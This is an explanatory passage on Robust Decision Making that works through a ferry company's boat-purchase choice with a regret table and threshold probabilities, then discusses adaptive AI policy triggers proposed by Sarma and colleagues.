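Some researchers start with the decision and leave the forecast until later. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes ask which actions today would serve people's long-term interests across many possible futures, instead of asking what the long-term future will bring. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes the method they helped to develop for deep uncertainty, where people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities. Analysts list the available strategies and simulate how each would do in a very large number of plausible futures. They look for the conditions under which a promising strategy fails, try to improve it, and test it again.

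The ferry company can use a small version of this. Its boats are old, and electric boats able to make the crossing may become available in five years or in twenty. It can buy diesel boats now, keep the old boats and wait, or buy more expensive diesel boats that it can later convert to electric power. The table shows its total profit over 25 years in each case, in millions of dollars.

| Choice | Electric boats arrive early | Electric boats arrive late | Largest regret |
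|---|---|---|---|
| Buy diesel boats | 10 | 40 | 25 |
| Keep the old boats | 35 | 5 | 35 |
| Buy convertible boats | 28 | 32 | 8 |

Regret, as defined in the course slides *Lecture 04* (2025), is the difference between the best profit possible in a given future and the profit from the company's choice. For example, if electric boats arrive early, buying diesel boats earns 10 million when waiting would have earned 35 million, so the regret is 25 million.

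Convertible boats always earn a little less than whichever choice turns out best, but they have the highest average profit whenever the chance of early arrival is between 31% and 79%. Two managers who put that chance at 40% and 70% can therefore agree to order the boats without settling whose estimate is right.

The result depends on which futures the company includes. Suppose it adds one in which a bridge opens. In that future, it would lose $20 million on diesel boats, $30 million on convertible ones, and $2 million if it had kept the old boats. The largest regret for convertible boats rises to $28 million, so the diesel boats, at $25 million, now look like the safest choice. The bridge changes the ranking even if it has only a one in a thousand chance of opening, because the largest regret is calculated without using probabilities.

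The company can deal with this by asking how likely the bridge would have to be to change its decision. If early and late arrival are otherwise equally likely, convertible boats have the highest average profit until the chance of a bridge exceeds 26%. Above that, the company should keep its old boats. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, warns that the quest for predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous. A rough prediction is still useful in this example, because the company only has to judge whether the chance of a bridge is more or less than about a quarter.

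A company can often do better still by not deciding everything at once. It might replace one boat now and order the others when it knows more about the bridge. Lempert and his co-authors favour such adaptive strategies. Sarma and colleagues recommend them for AI, and think governments can adjust employment policy as they see effects on jobs and productivity, but should base security measures on what AI systems can do. This distinction makes sense because a government can start retraining workers after some have lost their jobs, whereas stronger defences are of little use after a cyberattack has succeeded.

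Adaptive plans need clear triggers, or people will keep putting off the decision. Sarma and colleagues propose that governments rethink any assumption that AGI is far away if AI completes software projects of several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. The software trigger is fairly easy to check, but the research trigger is harder because people don't even agree on how much AI already speeds up programmers. A government that wants to use the research trigger should decide in advance who will measure the automation and how.
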